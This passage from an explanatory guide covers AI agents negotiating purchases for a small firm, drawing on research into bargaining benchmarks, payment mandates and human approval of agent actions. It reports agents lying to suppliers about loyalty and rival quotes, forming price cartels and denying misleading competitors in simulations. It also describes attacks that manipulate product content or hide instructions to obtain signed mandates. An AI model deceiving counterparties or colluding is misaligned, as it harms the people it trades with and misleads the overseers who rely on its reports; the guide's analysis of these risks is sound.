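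Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses in the version that Google released in April 2026. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of installation. No complete public installation existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences. The signatures protect a mandate after someone has signed it, but not the product descriptions, messages and search results that led to it. An attacker who manipulates these can get a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't want. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an earlier version with hidden instructions and found the same gap.

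If the owner's supplier ever accepts such mandates, she should ask who can see the budget. In AP2, the payment mandate goes to the payment side and the checkout mandate to the merchant. That separation matters more in bargaining than in buying at fixed prices, because a supplier that sees her limit can ask for that amount. For now, she will probably pay the seal supplier by invoice, and the nearest equivalent to a mandate is a spending cap on a company card or bank account. But a cap doesn't stop the agent from promising to buy, and the supplier may still expect her to keep the promise.

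### What enforcement can't fix

A program enforces a wrong limit as reliably as a right one. If the limit is too low because the agent overlooked the rival's freight charge, the program will reject an offer the owner should have taken. In their security requirements for payment mandates, Aviv and colleagues likewise include enforcing the user's conditions but don't assume that those conditions express what the user meant.

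A maximum price also doesn't protect the owner from suspiciously cheap offers. A seal at $6.00 passes every check she has set, but it may be counterfeit or never arrive. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested agents with deep, unexplained discounts from sellers that had no ratings. Some models refused however permissive their instructions were, while others became less careful as the instructions became more permissive. The owner can also set a minimum price, so that the agent must check with her before accepting anything below, say, $8.50.

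The same paper found that agents bought items that were within the price limit but that the user had said she disliked. People disagreed about what the agent should do when an item was a poor match for the user's taste: 24% thought it shouldn't buy the item, 47% wanted it to ask, and 29% would have let it buy. A price limit doesn't cover this case, so the instructions have to specify what the agent should do.

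Contract clauses are harder to handle. Suppose the supplier offers $9.40 per seal, or $11,280 a year, with delivery in two weeks and a twelve-month warranty. The attached terms renew the contract automatically at list price unless the owner cancels 90 days before it ends. They also limit the supplier's liability to the price of the seals, so she may have to pay for the damage if a faulty seal floods a customer's plant. The program approves the offer because it has no field for renewal or liability.

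The owner could add fields and allow only one answer in each, such as "no renewal". But the agent would have to fill them in from the supplier's document, and it might miss or misread a clause. It would be safer to let the agent conclude a deal only on the firm's own standard order form, which a lawyer has read once. If the supplier sends a different document or adds a sentence, the program stops the process and sends the document to the owner. The program can reliably detect a changed form without understanding the change. But many suppliers insist on their own terms, and she will need someone who can read those.

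## Poor deals that stay inside the limits

Suppose the supplier would accept as little as $9.00 a seal rather than lose the pump-repair firm's business. The owner's limit is $9.75, so the program that checks her agent's offers will approve any price between the two, even though she would pay $900 a year more at $9.75 than at $9.00 (1,200 seals × $0.75).

Researchers measure how good a bargain was by the share of the surplus that each side gets:

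buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

| Price | Passes the check | Owner's share | Her yearly gain over switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.70 | Yes | 7% | $60 |
| $9.39 | Yes | 48% | $432 |
| $9.10 | Yes | 87% | $780 |

Filling in the third column requires knowing both sides' limits. Researchers know both in a simulation because they set them, which is why almost all the evidence on how well agents bargain comes from simulations. The main exception is Anthropic's Project Deal, in which the goods were real and each agent had $100 to spend.

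### A bargaining game with a known best result

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut ran 9,840 simulated negotiations for *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The paper's formulas show that the best contract leaves them about $2,160 to divide when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

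Delay also reduces profit in the game. Each side has a patience figure between 0 and 1, which economists call a discount factor, and every round after the first multiplies its profit by that figure. Both agents know both figures. A profit of $1,000 agreed in round three counts as $810 for a side with a patience of 0.9 and $160 for a side with a patience of 0.4.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a theoretical benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side does as well as it can against the other's strategy, given its beliefs about what it can't see, and it updates those beliefs after every offer. For example, a seller that doesn't know the demand can learn something about it when a buyer refuses a large order. Players who followed this equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average. They would agree immediately if the buyer opened. If the seller opened, a buyer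 with high demand would accept, and a buyer with low demand would make a counteroffer that the seller would accept in round two.

In the main experiment, where each model bargained against a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. Most of the shortfall came from poor contract terms, about a quarter from failed talks, and an eighth from contracts on which one side lost money. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average. Sellers that made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, a quantity halfway between the two demand levels and not the best for either kind of buyer.

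The game reduces the surplus with every round, so the delay removed 21% to 34% of it, depending on the patience figures. Liang and Xu call this a stress test, since a round between two agents takes only seconds. The pump repairer would hardly notice two extra rounds with a supplier's agent. They would matter more if she had a week's worth of seals left and was negotiating with a sales clerk who answered once a day.

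### What a better model improves

The nine models fall into three tiers. These are the results when each model bargained against its own copy:

| Tier | Models | Share of possible surplus | Rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

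Every agent had instructions to reject loss-making contracts, meaning those on which either side expects to lose money. Among the baseline models, 36.2% of GPT-4o mini's negotiations still ended in such a contract, compared with 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 2.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the three that is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The other two are also the oldest models in the test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

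In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. In the other 29, the seller agreed to a price below its cost. The buyer has the harder calculation because it must estimate how many units it will sell, while the seller only multiplies its cost by the quantity. Liang and Xu consider an automatic check of both sides' profits essential for the baseline models.

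The flagship models did slightly worse against models from other providers. Three of 1,440 such negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

### How the two sides divide the surplus

Two copies of the same model don't always split the surplus evenly, even though they are equally capable. The buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The differences between the companies' flagship models were even larger.

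Liang and Xu also had the flagship models bargain against each other, with each model taking a turn as buyer and as seller. The table combines these results with those for identical copies and shows the buyer's share. The 59.1% is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
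| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller and 66.4% from a Qwen seller. If those shares applied to the $900 at stake over the seals, the owner would gain $341 a year against the GPT-5.2 seller and $598 against the Qwen seller. The $257 difference would depend entirely on which model the supplier used, and she might never find that out.

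Qwen3-Max may have been both the worst seller and the best buyer of the three models, which a single overall ranking of negotiating skill would not show. Against the same seller, Qwen did better than Gemini each time, by about five points when GPT-5.2 sold and seven when Gemini sold, although part of those gaps could be chance. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in these mixed pairs, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer, compared with about 60% for Qwen. But Gemini's average includes its negotiations with Qwen, the weakest seller, while Qwen's includes no seller that weak.

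### Why the more capable model can get less

Between two models from the same provider, the more capable one did get better deals. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 mini got 35.2% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer on average than GPT-5 mini and earned $931 per negotiation, compared with $680.

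Anthropic's stronger models also got better prices in Project Deal, where every agent ran on a Claude model. The result fits the pattern among one provider's models but doesn't show whether it holds across providers.

Capability helps a model work out which contracts are profitable, but how much of the profit it demands is a separate tendency. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned mostly about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its cost and wait for the buyer to respond, so its opening price was close to the lowest it could accept.

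An extreme opening offer gains little against an equally extreme one, which is why two copies of Gemini ended near an even split, but it gains a great deal against a seller that starts from its costs. These bargaining habits presumably come from differences in training, but the experiment can't show which part of the training is responsible.

Models may also adapt less than people do. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four models and found that the models opened at the extremes of the possible range no matter how strong their position was. People adjusted to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side.

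The habits show up in the agents' offers as well as their messages. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let agents exchange only numbers, the differences between providers remained, although some models' results changed. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when two copies of GPT-5 mini negotiated with each other, but it fell with two of the Gemini models.

The agents in the experiment had no price schedule like the one in the pump repairer's instruction sheet. If her agent follows the schedule, her choice of model should matter less than it did in the experiment, although the supplier's model can still affect her price.

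These rankings are already out of date because all three providers have released newer models. The experiment also included no models from Anthropic. Liang and Xu expect differences between providers to persist but say that the specific shares and rankings need regular retesting.

### Patience written into the prompt

An impatient negotiator usually gets a worse deal because the other side is more willing to wait. This also happened with the agents, but the effect was weaker than theory predicts. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the values were reversed, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark.

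The factors in Liang and Xu's calculation explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. They attribute 90% of that to patience, or about 14% of the total variation, more than to any other factor they included. The calculation doesn't include the provider.

A company can write any patience figure into its agent's prompt, even one that differs from its true patience. To test whether using a different figure helps, Liang and Xu kept the other side's patience at 0.9 and gave the agent a figure of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then valued the results using the company's true patience.

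- **When the true figure was 0.9**, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the true figure in the prompt. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower one. GPT-4o mini, for example, earned 278 more in simulated profit with 0.7 in its prompt.
- **When the true figure was 0.7**, seven of the nine sellers did better with 0.9 in the prompt. The best figure for buyers varied from model to model.

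These gains are probably too high, because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, and that setting may have done best partly by luck. The other agent also knew the figure in the prompt that told the owner's agent how patient to be. A real supplier wouldn't normally know this, so the experiment doesn't show what a secret instruction would do.

Her instruction sheet has no patience figure, but the deadline and the pace of concessions have a similar effect. She can compare a slow schedule with a faster one in her rehearsals. At least some rehearsals should use another provider's model as the supplier, since a model can get very different results against a copy of itself than against a different model.

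### Warmth, dominance and preparation

Liang and Xu gave every model the same kind of prompt, whereas the MIT competition ran every agent on GPT-4o mini and varied only the prompts. That competition is the source of the earlier advice to have the agent reason in writing. Liang and Xu count 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers in the final version. These negotiations were also simulated, and the contestants competed for prizes such as a training course.

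In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes the three cases in the final round. A buyer and a seller bargained over a chair, a landlord and a tenant over a rental contract, and a recruiter and a candidate over a job. Price was the only term in the chair negotiation, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, the agents could trade one term against another.

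Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (a friendly, sympathetic manner). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every kind of case, and in cases with several terms they also earned more points. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant (assertive) agents got more.

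So a warm agent can get worse terms in each deal but do better overall by closing more of them. In an invented example, a tough agent gets the seals for $9.20 but closes only half its deals, while a warm one gets them for $9.40 and closes nine out of ten. If the talks fail, the owner switches to the rival, which costs her the equivalent of $9.75.

| Agent | Gain if there is a deal | Chance of a deal | Average gain |
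|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | $660 | 50% | $330 |
| Friendly | $420 | 90% | $378 |

The friendly agent is the better choice here, but the tough one would be better if it closed 60% of its deals. An owner who looks only at the prices in signed contracts would choose the tough agent in both cases.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a negotiation contest in which one agent, "The Art of the Deal", had a prompt saying that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

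The contestants chose their own wording, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents also ran on an old model, the one that did worst on loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment. Newer models may respond differently to a friendly counterpart. There is some evidence that people respond as the agents did, which matters if the seal supplier's negotiator is a sales clerk. Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.54) between the impressions that agents made on people and those they made on other agents.

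Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will put up with rudeness. The seal supplier can probably manage without a customer who spends $12,000 a year, so the owner has good reason to keep her agent polite.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. It worked through its role, the importance of each term and the point at which it should walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues set out a fuller version of this preparation, used by the agent that earned the most points in the cases with several terms:

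1. Clarify its role and rank its goals.
2. Work out how much each term matters.
3. Set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point.
4. Assess what the other side probably wants and what it may know.
5. Compare several strategies and choose one.

The agent wrote out its reasoning in notes that its counterparts could not see. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest rating of any agent.

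The owner's instruction sheet covers the first three steps and, through its price schedule, much of the fifth. The sheet doesn't cover what the supplier wants, so she can have the agent write a short note on this before the talks and correct it using what she knows. For example, if the supplier once complained about small, irregular orders, she might get a lower price by offering a fixed delivery calendar, at no loss to herself.

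Some contestants also did well with messages designed to trick the other agent into revealing its private figures, which is another reason to keep the limit where the model can't access it.

### Repeated purchases from the same supplier

Each negotiation in the MIT competition was separate, but the owner will need seals again next year. *E-Commerce Bench* tests repeated bargaining by having each of 18 models run online stores for a simulated year. Each model starts with ¥100,000 and buys its stock from suppliers whose prices follow fixed rules. A supplier's lowest price for a product stays the same all year.

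In one example, a supplier called Ridge Express quotes ¥149.81 for a product but would accept as little as ¥101.27, a limit the agent can't see. Over nine purchases, the agent first made a run of deals near that limit, then accepted a much worse quote in one session, and the prices it paid never returned to their earlier level.

The supplier's lowest price hadn't changed, so the agent could still have gotten the old price again. The system doesn't automatically show the agent its past deals, and it removes old messages as the year goes on. An agent that doesn't write down its earlier prices therefore has no record to bargain from. Forgetting is a likely explanation for the higher prices, but this example alone can't prove it. The researchers also chose this case as an illustration, and another agent in the same figure got a lower price at nearly every reorder.

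The wider results suggest that these models struggle to learn from past deals. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved most, but Alibaba's Qwen team built both that model and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The owner can easily keep this record herself. If her agent accepts $9.70 this year when $9.40 was available, she loses $360, and she will probably lose it again if next year's agent treats $9.70 as the normal price. Over three years, the repeated loss would total $1,080. She should save every offer as well as the final price, and put the supplier's lowest past offer in the next instruction sheet. A real supplier's costs change, so last year's price is only a starting point.

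An agent can also agree to a reasonable price with a bad supplier. In the simulation, 152 of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent. Some won't sell below an inflated minimum, up to about one and a half times what an honest supplier would accept. Others agree to a normal price, then send defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order. Fraudulent suppliers open with quotes similar to those of honest suppliers but concede more slowly than even the toughest of them, so an agent that accepts early won't see the difference.

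Profit was a poor guide to how well a model handled suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning its ¥100,000 into more than ¥1.4 million, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet earned only a middling profit. The business results a vendor advertises for its agent may therefore not show what prices the owner will pay.

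### False claims to suppliers

An agent can also stay within its limits and get a good price by lying. Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an agent negotiates with suppliers while running a simulated vending machine business for a year, and that scores are averaged over five runs. The score depends only on the final bank balance, so a lie that lowers a price improves the result.

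Claude World reports that, in a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The agent had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%. The agent also quoted competitors' prices that were not in the simulation's data.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this later Anthropic model showed none of the deceptive behaviour seen in earlier versions, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found false claims again in a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

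These cases show that a newer model isn't necessarily more honest in a negotiation, and that a vendor's update could change how the owner's agent behaves even if her instructions stay the same. They are individual cases, so they don't establish how often an agent would lie for a real customer.

If the agent's lie to a supplier works, she has little reason to suspect it, because she sees only a lower price. But she can find it without a specialist, because she knows how many seals she buys and who else has quoted. She can search the log for claims about quantities, loyalty and other suppliers. Any mention of a rival's price breaks her instructions, even if the price is real. She could lose the supplier's trust over a lie, and it may also have legal consequences.

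The supplier's agent may also lie, for instance by claiming that another customer has offered $9.60 for the same stock. The owner's agent usually can't check this. A fixed price schedule helps because such a claim doesn't change the next offer.

### Agents that agree on prices

In the competitive version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

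Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose a cartel. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

AI agents sometimes break their agreements with each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

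That article also attributes a record profit of $11,182 to the broken agreements, but it appears to have combined two tests. TechFeed gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance when it ran a business without rival agents. In the competitive round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. So the round doesn't show that Opus 5 gained by breaking more agreements than any other agent.

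None of these cartels involved real customers. The agents could also communicate directly with one another, which competing seal suppliers' agents may not be able to do. But if suppliers did coordinate prices, the owner's limit wouldn't protect her, because she based it on a competitor's price.

Suppose her current supplier's agent and the rival's agent had agreed not to quote below $9.90. Switching would then cost her $10.15 a seal in the first year, more than she pays now, so her limit would rise to $10.00. An offer of $9.95 would pass the check and appear to save her $60 a year, even though her supplier could have sold to her at $9.00.

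Two similar quotes don't prove that the sellers coordinated, since they may have similar costs. The owner can ask for a third quote from a seller in another region, or from one where a person sets the prices. If that quote is much lower for the same seal on the same terms, she should recalculate her limit before her agent accepts anything.

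## Approving and judging a deal one could not have made

Suppose the supplier has agreed to sell the pump-repair firm 1,200 seals at $9.55 each, and the agent asks the owner to approve the contract. The program outside the model has already checked the price against her limit, so her approval helps only if she notices something the program couldn't. She knows how many seals are on the shelf and whether a large customer is about to leave, but not the lowest price the supplier would have accepted.

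Approval also has costs, because she may refuse good deals and reading takes time. For an average deal:

value of approval = (share of bad deals × chance she spots one × loss avoided) − (share of good deals × chance she refuses one × gain lost) − cost of her time

In an invented example, a manager who is not a specialist reviews every deal her agent proposes. Five percent of the deals are bad and would lose her $400 each, and she spots one in five of them. She wrongly refuses 2% of the good deals, which are worth $150 each, and spends five minutes on every deal at $40 an hour. Her review saves an average of $4.00 a deal, but the refusals cost $2.85 and her time costs $3.33, so she would be $2.18 a deal better off approving everything unread. If she spotted half the bad deals, reviewing would gain her $3.82 a deal.

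### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents did all the bargaining for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. The agents then advertised the volunteers' belongings on the company's Slack, made offers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend this arrangement for real use.

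The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods. Agents in that run made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Nobody knew which run was real until after the survey.

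| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating (4 is even) | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher, which could be chance |

The price gaps are large for goods with a median price of $12. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid above the asking price. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The two price estimates in the table use 782 deals from all four runs. They may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if its agents also found more promising partners.

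The volunteers showed little sign of noticing the difference between Opus and Haiku. Their fairness ratings for individual deals hovered around the middle of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). They also ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.345). The sample is too small to show that people couldn't see the difference, since the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%.

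The ranking was also hard because the runs gave people different items at different prices. The Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38 and the Opus agent sold the same one for $65, and anyone can see which price is better. It's harder to decide whether a bicycle and two books are a better result than a ruby sold at a good price.

The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes the models, and chose to take part. They traded used goods with colleagues on a $100 budget from the company, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. They were probably more forgiving than an owner with a $12,000 bill would be, but they also had more information to judge by than she does, since she sees one contract and no parallel run.

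One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would almost certainly have stopped the purchase if the agent had asked. An owner's approval can catch mistakes like this, such as an order for seals she already has, but it would probably not have caught the low price of the ruby.

### Overruling a stronger negotiator

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested what happens when people can step in during the bargaining. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour had a different private value for each player, so a swap could leave both sides better off. One player proposed a swap, and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of AI help in each:

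- **Adviser.** The AI recommends a move, and the player sends, changes or ignores it.
- **Coach.** The player drafts a move, and the AI comments on it.
- **Delegate.** The AI makes the move, and the player can't change it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all the help, and players could play any turn without it. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

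The groups' results didn't match these preferences. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 53.7% of the possible surplus. Access to the delegate raised that by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but not after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

The paper blames a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals before sending them, more often making the trades smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after the coach commented. Players preferred cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which often left surplus unclaimed.

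The figures only partly support this explanation. Accepted trades that began with the adviser created almost as much surplus as those the delegate proposed (3.20 against 3.29 per trade). The gap was wider for trades that players proposed on their own, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Good offers from the delegate may have improved everyone's trading, but it's also possible that stronger players chose not to use it. Waiting for the AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left people less time to consider the adviser's or coach's suggestions.

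Even if the filter caused all the damage, the owner's approval could still be useful. In the experiment, every chip had an exact value, and the agent bargained better than the average person. Nobody could count the chips twice or deliver the wrong ones, so a person had few serious mistakes to catch and many chances to make a good proposal worse. The owner's agent may have the wrong quantity or an incomplete freight cost, and correcting either could be worth more than a slightly better bargain. She also judges a finished contract, while the players rewrote offers during the talks. The result is a reason for her not to adjust the agent's offers round by round, but she should still check the quantity before she signs.

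### Approving without reading

Most of the evidence on approval habits comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a controlled experiment described on the same page, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

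Anthropic was making this check the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The check also can't replace judging a purchase, because it looks for commands that destroy data or send it to the wrong place and would not catch a seal price that is 40 cents too high.

The same company's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted a change, but people evidently don't approve whole plans automatically. The owner may therefore do more good by approving the quantity, the rival's quote and the instruction sheet before the talks than by approving individual offers during them.

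#### What the request leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that a request for approval may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Approve 1,200 seals at $9.55?" leaves out that another order for 600 is already on its way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak approval by users contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

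A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made silent errors. They often missed the errors while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed those errors. The owner would do the same if she confirmed that the contract has a price, a date and a signature line but never compared the quantity with her ledger.

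#### Rules that return the decision to the user

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who resemble the owner more than programmers do. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

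The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan's figures imply that about 60% of unwanted actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with about 40% in the group asked to approve each action.

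A rule protects the owner only if it decides the matter without needing her approval. If she knows she never wants a contract longer than a year, she should forbid the agent to agree to one rather than have it ask her each time, because by the thirtieth request she may say yes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make the result less safe. It compares two hypothetical reviewers, one who reads five requests carefully and one who has clicked through 300 by the time a harmful one appears. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits this comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that users may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working, rather than because they trust the agent.

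*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. It also reports that researchers expect attackers to wear reviewers down on purpose. For example, a dishonest supplier could send twenty trivial changes to a contract, followed by a costly one.

### Judging an expert system with help from another

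Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate relies on people recognising a false argument more easily when an equally capable opponent attacks it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related methods on 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. After reading a debate, people chose the right one of two answers 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. By design, about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the result is still not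 much better than guessing.

Advice from a single AI did worse. The AI was assigned to argue for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, and people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. An owner who asks only the agent that made a deal whether the deal is good is also relying on a single AI's advice, though a real agent should be right more often than one assigned a side.

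Combining several people's judgements helped more, and groups reached 65.3% when the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. Discussion after the debate added nothing. The owner could therefore have her bookkeeper and her senior mechanic read both arguments separately and give their verdicts before they talk.

#### Where the help failed

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5. They scored 55% by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both sides, which didn't improve their overall score but seemed to help when the model was wrong.

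In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a checking guide that GPT-4 had written for its own answer. Those with the guide scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to help. After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they treated any confirmed detail as support for the conclusion.

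These models are old, and newer ones would write better guides. But a more accurate model makes fewer errors and may defend them more convincingly. The owner could make the same mistake if she reads the agent's recommendation before looking for evidence, so she should first write down the quantity she needs and the freight she expects.

AI judges give mixed results too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

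The owner can still use debate by asking one agent for the best case for signing and another for the best case against, and having each name facts she can check. The second might point out that the contract renews automatically. Debate is less useful for judging the price. The experiments used questions with known answers, but no document she can open shows whether the supplier would have accepted $9.20, so both agents can argue plausibly and she can't tell which is right.

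### Why a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake

Suppose the first agent gets a cost wrong in 10% of contracts, and a second agent checking its work overlooks 20% of errors in general. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, 2% of contracts still contain an error after the check (0.10 × 0.20). But both agents may tend to make mistakes on the same contracts. If the second agent overlooks 70% of the first agent's errors, 7% of contracts still contain an error. In both cases, the owner sees the two agents agree on the contracts that are still wrong.

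Two copies of the same model may both misread "freight at cost" as free freight. A model from another company may read the term correctly, but it will probably still approve a contract for 2,400 seals if its file already lists that number as the firm's annual use.

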